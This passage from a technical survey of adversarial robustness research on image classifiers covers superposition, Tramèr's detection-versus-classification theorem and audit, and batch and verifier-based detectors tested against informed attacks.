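| Truck | 2 | 0 | −4 | −8 |

There is still more evidence for cat than for dog, but the network outputs "dog". Half of the perturbation concerns ships and trucks, which looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the layout. Its effect also depends on that layout. In a network that stored cat opposite truck and dog opposite ship, the same changes would cancel out, leaving the cat and dog scores at 9 and 6.

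Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD on networks of this kind with 6 to 90 classes, each with a third as many dimensions as classes. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, while random directions had a similarity of about 0. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

They then varied how often different inputs occurred together, because networks tend to arrange inputs that occur together so that they interfere less. With unrelated inputs, networks trained from different starting points had different layouts, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. With inputs related in pairs, 33% transferred. When relations among all the inputs forced the networks into nearly identical layouts, 98% transferred.

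The predictions were less accurate for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and narrowed the layer before the output. They predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when this layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The theory therefore worked better on the network with two dimensions, which was only 58.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten.

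Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also made the predictions more accurate in a network without a narrowed layer, apparently because it led the network to use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected this work to that of Ilyas and colleagues by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store and therefore less overlap. In the same kind of toy model, he made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, to represent robust and non-robust features. With adversarial training, the model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tried. With standard training, it kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

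The experiment's design partly determined its result. The attack could change the input by about a tenth of the input's average length, which by a rough calculation is at least five times the maximum strength of a weak feature, so those features were bound to be unreliable under attack. Elimadi acknowledges that it is still an open question whether real networks drop non-robust features in the same way.

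### What a detector could look for

None of these studies tests a detector, so their consequences for detection are inferences. If a perturbation changes features that the network also uses for correct decisions, each feature may still have an ordinary value. The attacked dog in the earlier example has a cat's texture, which is normal in itself. The masking effect could be just as hard to notice, because a photograph with slightly reduced contrast is not unusual.

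Perturbations that exploit superposition may be somewhat easier to detect. Stevinson and colleagues expect them to generally leave the data manifold, since natural images rarely activate features in the combinations needed to cause interference. Gorton and Lewis found a possible sign of this in the last stage of ResNet18, where their sparse autoencoder had an average of 126 active features for clean images and 351 for PGD images. Their standard errors imply that the count typically varies by only about 22 among clean images, so the count would separate those two groups almost perfectly.

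For the fast gradient sign method, however, the average in that stage was 128, almost the same as for clean images. A count of active features is also the kind of internal measurement that informed attackers had already learned to keep within the normal range. An attack might need to activate many features to reach very high confidence in the wrong class, but far fewer may be enough to change the label.

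The layout of features also helps explain why a perturbation can look like noise and still be highly structured. In the four-class example, someone who knows the layout can predict every change exactly, but a statistical test of the changes alone could barely distinguish them from random ones. A defender knows the layout of the defended network, but a detector based on it would not work on a network with a different layout. It might also miss perturbations that exploit another weakness, such as the overfitting in Nakkiran's squares.

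Under the feature account, the most general clue to a perturbation is a mismatch between features, such as a dog's ears with a cat's texture. To use this clue, a detector would have to recognise the ears reliably in an image that an attacker may have altered to fool the detector too, and a system that could do that could already label the dog correctly.

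## The proof that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, 2021–2022

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that a detector that withstands every perturbation up to a given size can be converted into a classifier that withstands perturbations up to half that size. The paper then worked out what 14 published detectors implied about classification. Because the resulting classifier may take impractically long to run, the theorem is more useful for judging claims about detectors than for building systems.

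### The theorem

In Tramèr's setting, a detector answers every input with either a label or a rejection. He defines three error rates:

- The risk is the share of clean inputs that the system fails to label correctly. Rejecting a clean input counts as a failure.
- The robust risk at distance ε applies to classifiers that cannot reject. It is the share of clean inputs for which at least one input within ε gets a wrong label.
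- The robust risk with detection at distance ε is the share of clean inputs for which the detector either fails on the clean input itself or accepts at least one input within ε under a wrong label.

Subtracting each of the last two from 100% gives the robust accuracy and the robust accuracy with detection. The condition on clean inputs excludes a detector that rejects everything. These are worst-case measures, so a detector that rejects almost all the harmful perturbations of an image still fails on that image if it accepts one.

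Suppose a detector has risk α, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. The theorem states that one can then construct a classifier with risk at most α, and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, in three steps:

1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and outputs that input's label.
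3. If the search finds nothing, it outputs a random label.

For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, with one class's clean inputs at 0 and the other's at 10. The detector accepts any input within 1 of either point, assigns it that point's class, and rejects the rest. With ε = 8, an attacker can move an input from 0 only as far as 8, and the other class's accepted region starts at 9, so the detector withstands every attack.

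The classifier has to withstand shifts of up to 4. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it and the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only accepted inputs in that range lie between 0 and 1 and belong to the first class, so the classifier returns the correct class. If the attacker moves the input to 6, beyond that limit, the detector also rejects it, but the classifier searches from 2 to 10, finds accepted inputs only near 10, and returns the wrong class.

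No classifier on this line can withstand attacks of size 5, because an input at 5 might have come from either class. A detector that accepts only the exact points 0 and 10 withstands any attack smaller than 10. Detection is therefore easier by a factor of two in distance, which is why the paper's title includes the word "nearly".

The general proof follows the same path. Take a clean input x on which the detector is robust at distance ε, and let the attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

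d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector labels x′ correctly too. The classifier therefore succeeds at distance ε/2 on every input on which the detector succeeds at distance ε. On clean inputs it copies every label the detector gives, so its clean accuracy is at least as high.

Tramèr compares the construction to minimum distance decoding, a standard method for correcting errors in transmitted messages. A sender who repeats every bit three times transmits 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets something like 001 or 011 and knows that an error has occurred. The receiver then chooses the nearest valid message. If the sender transmitted 000, this corrects 001 but wrongly turns 011 into 111. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. In the analogy, clean images are the valid messages and the perturbation is the noise.

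The search in the second step makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with a search radius of 4/255 each can take about nine levels, so there are roughly 10²⁹³¹ images to check. A gradient search would be far quicker, but on a deep network it can miss inputs that the detector accepts.

### From a classifier back to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2, one can build a detector whose risk, and whose robust risk with detection at distance ε, are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier on an input x̂, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the classifier labels differently, and rejects x̂ if it finds one.

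To see why this works, suppose the detector accepts x̂ under a wrong label, at a distance of at most ε from the clean input x. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂. This includes the point halfway between x and x̂, which is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x to begin with. (Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but the proof needs a halfway point. One always exists under the L2 and L-infinity norms, though not under L0. If two images differ in three pixels, no third image is within 1.5 pixels of both.)

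On the line, a classifier that changes its answer at 5 withstands attacks of size 4. The new detector searches within 4 of each input, so it rejects everything between 1 and 9, which makes it nearly the same as the detector in the earlier example.

This direction lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean inputs near the boundary. It labels a clean input correctly only if the classifier is robust there, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, a survey by Bunzel (2026), labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at an L-infinity distance of 8/255. The construction would turn it into a detector for perturbations of up to 16/255, but about 18% of all clean images would be labelled correctly by the classifier and rejected by the detector. On a service with few attacks,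 nearly all the detector's rejections would be false alarms.

### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr introduces the audit with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. The first is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. Researchers would be suspicious of this claim, because the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at that distance. The second is a detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. By the theorem, the two claims are equivalent apart from computing time, though the second may sound more modest because many researchers assumed detection was easier.

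He then examined 14 published detectors for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If a paper gave separate error rates, he combined them:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false-positive rate − false-negative rate − classification error

The false-negative rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses. The formula may count the same image twice, such as when a detector flags a clean image that the classifier also mislabels, so it tends to understate what a paper claimed. He mostly avoided papers that reported only an AUC, which gives no useful bound.

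The claim for a CIFAR-10 detector that Miller, Wang and Kesidis published in 2019 was 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9, meaning that for three test images in four, no perturbation of up to 2.9 gets past the detector with a wrong label. If the claim is true, the detector can be used to build a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, half that distance. When the detector rejects an image that an attacker has altered by up to 1.45, the classifier searches within another 1.45 for an image the detector accepts and uses that image's label. Any image it finds is within 2.9 of the original, so the label is correct for those three images in four. The best classifier at the time, by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), reached 30% robust accuracy at 1.45.

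The table shows this detector and seven that earlier sections described.

| Detector | Dataset | Claimed distance | Implied robust accuracy at half the distance | Best known classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
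| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier would have beaten the best one known, nine of them by at least 11 percentage points and the other three by two, four and seven. Tramèr describes the implied accuracies as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of them. None of the papers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr likens this to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described for supposed mathematical breakthroughs, that a method seems to prove something much stronger that its authors never discuss.

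The figures are inflated mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, while Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. Some papers tested adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported that their MNIST detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks with an L2 size of up to 8.9, while flagging up to 20% of clean digits. An L2 distance of 8.9 is much greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace a three with a genuine eight, which no detector should flag.

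Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise test was one of the two detectors that passed, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already bypassed it in 2020.

### How surprising a slow classifier would be

The audit compares impractically slow classifiers with practical ones, so how convincing it is depends on whether unlimited computing time would make robust classification much easier. If it would, a detector that implies a very robust but slow classifier might not be a breakthrough.

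Tramèr argues that it probably would not, because what is lacking seems to be data. He cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that, for an artificial task with two bell-curve classes, robust classification requires more training examples than ordinary classification, regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. The theorem's classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and it uses its extra computing time only when classifying an input. Tramèr presents this as evidence and accepts that the question is open.

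Later experiments partly support him. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images generated by a diffusion model. Robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one. The extra data helped, but producing it took computation, so a shortage of data is harder to separate from a shortage of computing power than the argument implies.

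### Certified detectors

A certified defence comes with a proof, for each input, that no perturbation within the budget can cause an error. Its robust accuracy is therefore a guaranteed minimum that stronger attacks cannot lower.

A certified classifier also gives a practical version of the converse construction. The detector tries to prove that no nearby input is labelled differently, instead of searching for one, and rejects the input if the proof fails. The proof can fail on robust inputs, so this detector rejects more inputs than the ideal one.

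Tramèr compared two certified defences for CIFAR-10, a classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) and a detector by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021).

| Detector's L-infinity budget | Certified accuracy of the detector | Certified accuracy of the classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The agreement is close to what the theorem predicts if both fields have progressed equally far, but it is modest evidence because it rests on two pairs of numbers. Tramèr adds that the theorem means less for certified defences, because with unlimited computing time one could certify any robust classifier by checking every input within the perturbation budget.

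### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Robust accuracy has improved since the audit. Bunzel's July 2026 survey covers the RobustBench leaderboard, whose newest model dates from 2024. The table lists the most robust model in each category.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
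| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported almost the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 74.97% for the L-infinity budget and 86.06% for the L2 budget. Their clean accuracies were higher, at 95.76% and 97.00%.

These gains would not make the most ambitious claims in the audit plausible. Lee and colleagues' result implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 10/255. The best listed model has 75% at 8/255, and its accuracy cannot rise with a larger budget. Hendrycks and Gimpel's result implies 76% at 5/255 on ImageNet, where the best listed model has 62% at 4/255.

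The Miller comparison is harder to update because neither source gives a figure for an L2 distance of 1.45. To match the implied 75%, the current best model would have to lose only about 12 points between distances of 0.5 and 1.45. The 2021 classifier lost 36 points between 0.85 and 1.45, falling from 66% to 30%, so the claim probably still exceeds what classifiers can do, though a model trained for the larger distance might lose less. The result could well have changed for claims that exceeded the 2021 classifiers by less. Feinman and colleagues' implied 43% was only seven points above the best classifier of 2021, so a modest improvement would close that gap.

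### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem leaves open the possibility of a general pattern in adversarial perturbations, but it implies that solving either detection or robust classification would largely solve the other. By the converse, a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 8/255 would yield a detector with 95% robust accuracy at 16/255. Whatever that detector measured would be a reliable sign of attack up to that budget, although measuring it might take a great deal of computation.

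The theorem also does not apply to the detection of fixed attacks. A high detection score on PGD images, for instance, does not imply anything about robust classification, and the measurements in the 12 papers may be accurate for the attacks they used.

Detection could also be computationally easier than robust classification. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn a robust classifier. A practical detector might still exist for such a task, because the robust classifier built from it using the theorem would be impractical to run.

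Limits that hold for all classifiers, however slow, do carry over. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that on some tasks any sufficiently accurate classifier must be fragile at a certain distance ε. By the theorem, any equally accurate detector must then be fragile at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the distance as ε/2 at this point, but the theorem leads to 2ε.)

Finally, the proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the size of an adversarial patch, a small region that an attacker may change freely, does not. Suppose an attacker changes a 5 × 5 square in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier's search then changes another in the bottom right. Each change is a patch of 25 pixels, but the smallest square that contains both is the whole image of 1,024. The search could therefore reach images that the detector's guarantee does not cover. Whether a similar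 theorem holds for patches is an open question.

### Rejections that cost something

Tramèr's definition allows a detector to reject any altered input without penalty, however slight the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) showed that a detector can therefore score well even if it rejects inputs with very small changes. One MNIST detector rejected 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Yet for 99.3% of the test digits, it rejected at least one perturbation no larger than 0.02. A self-driving car with such a detector might need human help whenever a speed-limit sign looked slightly unusual.

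They therefore required correct labels for all perturbations up to a fraction α of the budget, and allowed rejection only beyond that. For tasks with two classes, they extended Tramèr's converse by rejecting inputs within a chosen distance of the classifier's boundary. With the best choice of that distance, their bound requires a classifier that is robust at

(1 + α) · ε / 2

When α is 0, this is Tramèr's ε/2. When α is 1, the detector must not reject any altered input within the budget, and the advantage disappears. With a budget of 8/255 and α = 1/4, the detector must correctly label inputs changed by up to 2/255, and the classifier has to withstand 5/255 instead of 4/255. Chen and colleagues proved that their bound is tight, so part of the apparent advantage of detection comes from not counting rejections of altered inputs as errors.

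### Learners that see the attack first

The theorem covers models that stay fixed during the attack. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied transduction, in which the defender chooses a model only after receiving the unlabelled test inputs, some of which may have been altered. They combined transduction with Tramèr's converse, rejecting inputs within ε/3 of the boundary.

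In theory, if the classes are far enough apart for transduction alone to handle perturbations of size ε, adding rejection can extend this to 3ε. The number of training examples the combination needs grows in proportion to a standard measure of the classifier family's complexity, whereas the number required by the known guarantee for rejection alone grows exponentially. However, the procedure may fail to find a suitable model, and then the guarantee does not apply.

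Their practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they cite. That comparison favors their method, because only their method gets credit for rejecting inputs. Tramèr's theorem suggests comparing their method with a classifier at 4/255 instead, where the best model in his audit had already reached 79%.

### When both sides have limited computing power

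Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, asked whether the link between detection and robust classification still holds when attackers and defenders both have limited resources. They proved that, for classification, defending by detecting attacks is equivalent to defending by answering correctly. For generative tasks, where an input can have many correct answers, they relied on several cryptographic assumptions to construct a case in which a defender can answer correctly but cannot detect attacks.

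In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove a related result about strong and weak parties, where a weak party has roughly the square root of a strong party's computing resources. For every learnable classification task, either a strong defender can publish a model and a flagging rule that hold up against all weak attackers, or a strong attacker has a single method that fools all weak defenders without their noticing, or both. Tramèr's reduction does not apply directly because the attacker may submit any input, not just a small change to a natural one.

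Part of the rule is to flag an input when two of the defender's models disagree. In classification only one label can be right, so a disagreement means at least one model is wrong. The same proof does not work for generative tasks, because two different answers may both be correct.

Gluch and colleagues also describe an artificial classification task in which detection fails. Every natural input contains a public encryption key, one bit in plain form and an encrypted copy of the same bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A classifier can get the label by reading the plain bit. An attacker who replaces the plain bit with a random one makes that classifier wrong about half the time, and no efficient defender can do better or recognise the altered inputs without breaking the encryption. The attack leaves a pattern, because the two bits often disagree, but only someone with the secret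 key can see it.

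## Tests on groups of inputs and detectors trained against informed attackers, 2021–2026

Most detectors described so far test a single image using a rule that attackers can study and evade. From 2021 on, some researchers built detectors that test a batch of images together, and others trained detectors on attacks designed to evade them.

### How small shifts add up

Suppose some measurement varies among clean images with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises it by 0.3. A detector with a threshold that flags 5% of clean images catches only about 9% of adversarial ones. But the average over 100 independent images has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the same shift is three standard deviations. At the same false-positive rate, a test on the average catches about 91% of batches made up entirely of adversarial images.

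The advantage shrinks quickly when most of the batch is clean. If only 10 of the 100 images are adversarial, the average rises by 0.03, and the test again catches about 9% of such batches. To get back to 91%, the test would need batches of 10,000 images with the same proportion of adversarial ones.

### Repairing the discrepancy test

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner had found that the maximum mean discrepancy could not tell even 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues blamed the way researchers had applied the test. It relies on a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two images are. For clean images x and images under test y,

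discrepancy² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both sets come from the same source, images resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

Earlier tests used a simple Gaussian kernel, which gives no extra weight to the differences that matter, and did not tune it. Gao and colleagues used a kernel that also compares the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer, where clean and adversarial images differed most. They tuned the kernel on part of the images, choosing the settings that made the discrepancy largest relative to its standard deviation, and ran the test on the rest.

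The third change was that Gao and colleagues set the threshold with a resampling method designed for dependent data. The usual method, which shuffles images between the two sets, assumes that the images are independent. If an attacker submits several altered versions of one picture, that assumption fails, and the false-positive rate can rise well above the intended 5%.

On sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, their test had the highest detection rate of the tests compared on six attacks. It also worked when the attacker used a different network from the one that supplied the features. Versions of the test that used LID or Mahalanobis scores flagged far more than 5% of clean sets.

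They then tried an attack that lowered the test's statistic while raising the classifier's loss. It fooled the classifier on 61% of images, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and the test still detected it. They argued that the test is hard to evade because it retunes its kernel on each batch.

*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) overturned that result with a better attack. The attack altered images in groups of 250 so that each group's outputs resembled those of clean images at every layer of the network. On a CIFAR-10 network, 97% of the altered images produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen. Gao and colleagues' test had needed at most 50 images to catch standard attacks every time. With these altered images, it detected none of the batches of 100, 2% of the batches of 200 and 6% of the batches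 of 300.

The attack did not remove the difference completely. Kaya and colleagues gave the test 1,000 adversarial images and another 1,000 for tuning the kernel, though few defenders will ever have 2,000 images from one attacker. With these images, the test detected 78% of batches, with a false-positive rate of 4%.

### Comparing one image with many clean ones

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, used the same discrepancy formula to judge single images. They began with the score, the gradient of the log probability density of natural images, which diffusion models learn to estimate. The score gives the direction in which a small change would make an image more probable, and how quickly its log probability density would rise.

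Adversarial images tend to have longer score vectors than clean ones, but at any single noise level the two groups overlap heavily. The expected perturbation score therefore averages over many levels:

S(x) = average over t of ∇ₓ log pₜ(x)

Here pₜ is the distribution of natural images after t steps of added noise. The detector computes S for the incoming image and for each image in a clean set, then measures the discrepancy between the incoming image's S and those of the clean set.

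Zhang and colleagues worked out a simple case in which natural images follow a normal distribution with variance σ². Before any noise is added, a perturbation ε causes a score shift of size ε/σ². A perturbation therefore stands out more when natural images vary less, which resembles the older idea that attacks push images off the data manifold. Noise increases the variance and shrinks the shift, so they used only light noise, from the first 20 of 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and the first 50 on ImageNet.

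Zhang and colleagues' detector had an AUC above 0.999 on all seven attacks in their main comparison, on both datasets, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. On ImageNet, LID and the Mahalanobis distance had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.98. When the adversarial images came from a different network, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell to between 0.77 and 0.85, while the new detector's AUC hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the new detector modelling natural images rather than one classifier's response to them.

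These are among the best figures in the literature, but each test used only 500 clean images. Even a detector that flags none of the 500 could have an actual false-positive rate of about 0.6%, or 6,000 false flags per million clean images. The paper also labels AutoAttack and a second attack "adaptive", but does not describe either as taking the detector into account. The paper on a later batch test, *USAD*, describes the method as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that also use diffusion models.

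### USAD

In *USAD*, published in June 2026, Zhou, Tian and colleagues argued that the discrepancy mainly compares the averages of two sets, while attacks may change how widely the images are spread without changing their average. They measured two kinds of change in the classifier's last hidden layer.

The variance discrepancy compares the spread of the clean images with that of the batch:

spread = average k(y, y) − average k(y, y′)

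The statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. With their kernel, an image's similarity to itself is 1, so each spread is 1 minus the average similarity. If the average similarity is 0.6 for pairs of different clean images and 0.5 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5, and the statistic is 0.01.

The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures how the network reacts to noise, much as Roth and colleagues' test did in 2019. For each image, it adds faint random noise 200 times and computes a covariance matrix of the features. It then applies the discrepancy formula to the matrices instead of the images. USAD combines the two statistics into one number, giving less weight to what they have in common.

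To set the threshold, USAD pools the batch with the clean reference images, shuffles the pool 100 times, splits it in two after each shuffle, and recomputes the number. It flags the batch if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. If the batch comes from the same source as the reference images, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so the false-positive rate cannot exceed 5%. This limit holds for any attack and any network because it applies only to clean batches.

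The table gives the share of fully adversarial CIFAR-10 batches that each test detected at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Each informed attack lowered the statistic used by the test in its row while raising the classifier's loss.

| Test and attack | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, PGD | 29% | 49% | 65% | 83% |
| USAD, PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
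| Spread alone, informed attack | 19% | 33% | 42% | 61% |
| Response to noise alone, informed attack | 39% | 71% | 77% | 91% |
| USAD, informed attack | 82% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Detecting every batch of ten is a large improvement on the earlier test. The results against informed attackers are less secure, because Zhou and colleagues report using only five steps in their iterative attacks, whereas Kaya and colleagues used 200. In a supplementary experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran a stronger informed attack, a 200-step version of Carlini-Wagner. With this longer search, USAD went from detecting nearly every batch to detecting only 44.8% of batches of 50, although the perturbations had an average L2 size of just 0.072, less than half the CIFAR-10 average in the 2017 retest. A recent single-image detector caught none of the images from the same kind of attack.

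Even against an uninformed attacker, USAD needs a reasonably strong perturbation to work reliably. It detected only 30% of batches of 50 inputs perturbed with AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255.

### What a batch test cannot do

A service rarely receives fully adversarial batches. Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images with PGD images made at 8/255, a budget at which USAD easily detects fully adversarial batches. The clean reference set contained 100 images.

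| Share of the batch that is adversarial | Detected, batch of 50 | Detected, batch of 200 | Detected, batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

When 1% of the images were adversarial, USAD flagged 7% of batches of 1,000, hardly more than its false-positive rate. Zhou and colleagues show that when the adversarial share halves, detection needs about four times as many images and a larger reference set. On a service with 100 attacks in a million images, the share is 0.01%. By that rule, detection would need about a million times as many images as it does at a 10% share, far more than the service receives.

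The test suits attacks that arrive together, as when an attacker alters many frames of a video. On 40-frame clips from 65 attacked videos, it detected 81.5%, with no false alarms.

A flagged batch also may not be adversarial. The 5% guarantee applies only if clean inputs keep coming from the same source as the reference images. Zhou and colleagues found that the two statistics flagged 8% and 10% of clean batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten kinds of object. They partly fixed this by raising the thresholds so that only 1% of those batches were flagged, and each statistic still detected over 99% of PGD batches.

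A batch test cannot identify individual adversarial images, whatever threshold it uses. The spread of a batch is an average over pairs, so it is undefined for a single image. If five images in a flagged batch of 50 are adversarial, rejecting the batch also rejects 45 clean ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images by how much each contributed to the alarm, or passing the batch to a single-image detector, but the false-positive guarantee covers neither step. In the example with a shift of 0.3, 38% of clean images score higher than a typical adversarial one, so ranking would help little. A service that answers immediately will also give its wrong answers before the batch is complete.

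Batch tests can do well without contradicting Tramèr's theorem because the theorem concerns decisions about single inputs. These tests give good evidence that common attacks change the distribution of a network's features. But Kaya and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker can undo most of that change and still fool the network.

### Training a verifier on attacks against it

The other approach trains the detector on attacks designed to evade it. Metzen and colleagues had already done this in 2017, with some success against the kind of informed attack used in training. But *Are Odds Really Odd?* later reported that a logit-based detector still failed after repeated training against attacks aimed at it.

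Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, published the most detailed recent attempt in November. Their system uses two networks. A classifier gives the label, and a separate verifier judges whether to accept it. They built it in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier and froze it.
2. For each class, they compared the classifier's inner activity on genuine members with its activity on images attacked to receive that label. They picked up to 256 activation values that best separated the two groups. The typical values among genuine members, and their usual spread, form the class's activation signature.
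3. They copied the classifier to make the verifier, and trained the copy on clean images and on adversarial images aimed at both networks.
4. They used clean images to set a rejection threshold for each class.

The attack in the third step changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 and takes seven steps to lower the sum

classifier's loss for the wrong class − verifier's loss for the right class + 0.05 × mismatch with the wrong class's signature

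The first term makes the classifier err, and the second makes the verifier fail to recover the correct label. The last makes the classifier's internal representation of the image resemble that of a real image from the wrong class. The verifier then learns to give such images their original labels. An extra term keeps the verifier's probabilities close to the classifier's on clean images.

The signatures play no part after training. For an incoming image, the system computes

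anomaly = 1 − verifier's probability for the classifier's label

and rejects the image if the anomaly reaches the threshold for that label. About 5% of clean images with the label exceed it. For example, suppose the classifier labels an image "cat", and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.3 and "dog" 0.6. The anomaly is 0.7. If the threshold for cats is 0.9, the system accepts the label, although the verifier's own first choice is "dog".

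The calibrated rule must accept some images on which the classifier and verifier disagree. On the same 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was 93.4% accurate and the verifier 85.7%, so their labels differed on at least 7.7% of images, but the rule flagged only 5.6%. An attacker therefore doesn't have to change the verifier's first choice, as long as the verifier gives some probability to the wrong class.

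### Results under informed attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their verifier and four simpler detectors, tailoring each attack to the detector being tested. The simpler detectors used the classifier's highest softmax probability, an "energy" score computed from all its logits, a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression trained on inner activity. The table covers CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 and counts only attacks that fooled the classifier.

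| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.79 | 39% | 57% |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.03 | 0.5% | 99% |
| Energy | 0.02 | 0.6% | 99% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.01 | 0% | 100% |
| Logistic regression on activity | 0.03 | 0% | 98% |

(The verifier's 39% and 57% do not add up to 100%, probably because the last column uses the separate thresholds for each class, which flagged slightly more than 5% of clean images.)

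An AUC near zero means that the attack made almost every adversarial image look more normal than almost every clean one. The verifier's AUC is clearly higher, and its results on house numbers and on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, were similar. But it still accepts more than half of the successful attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 22%.

Even the 57% figure may make the detector look more robust than it is. Each attack had to produce one wrong class fixed in advance, although a real attacker could try all nine wrong classes and keep whichever worked best. Bryniarski and colleagues had also shown that attacks with two aims often search badly, so a better-designed attack might get more images accepted.

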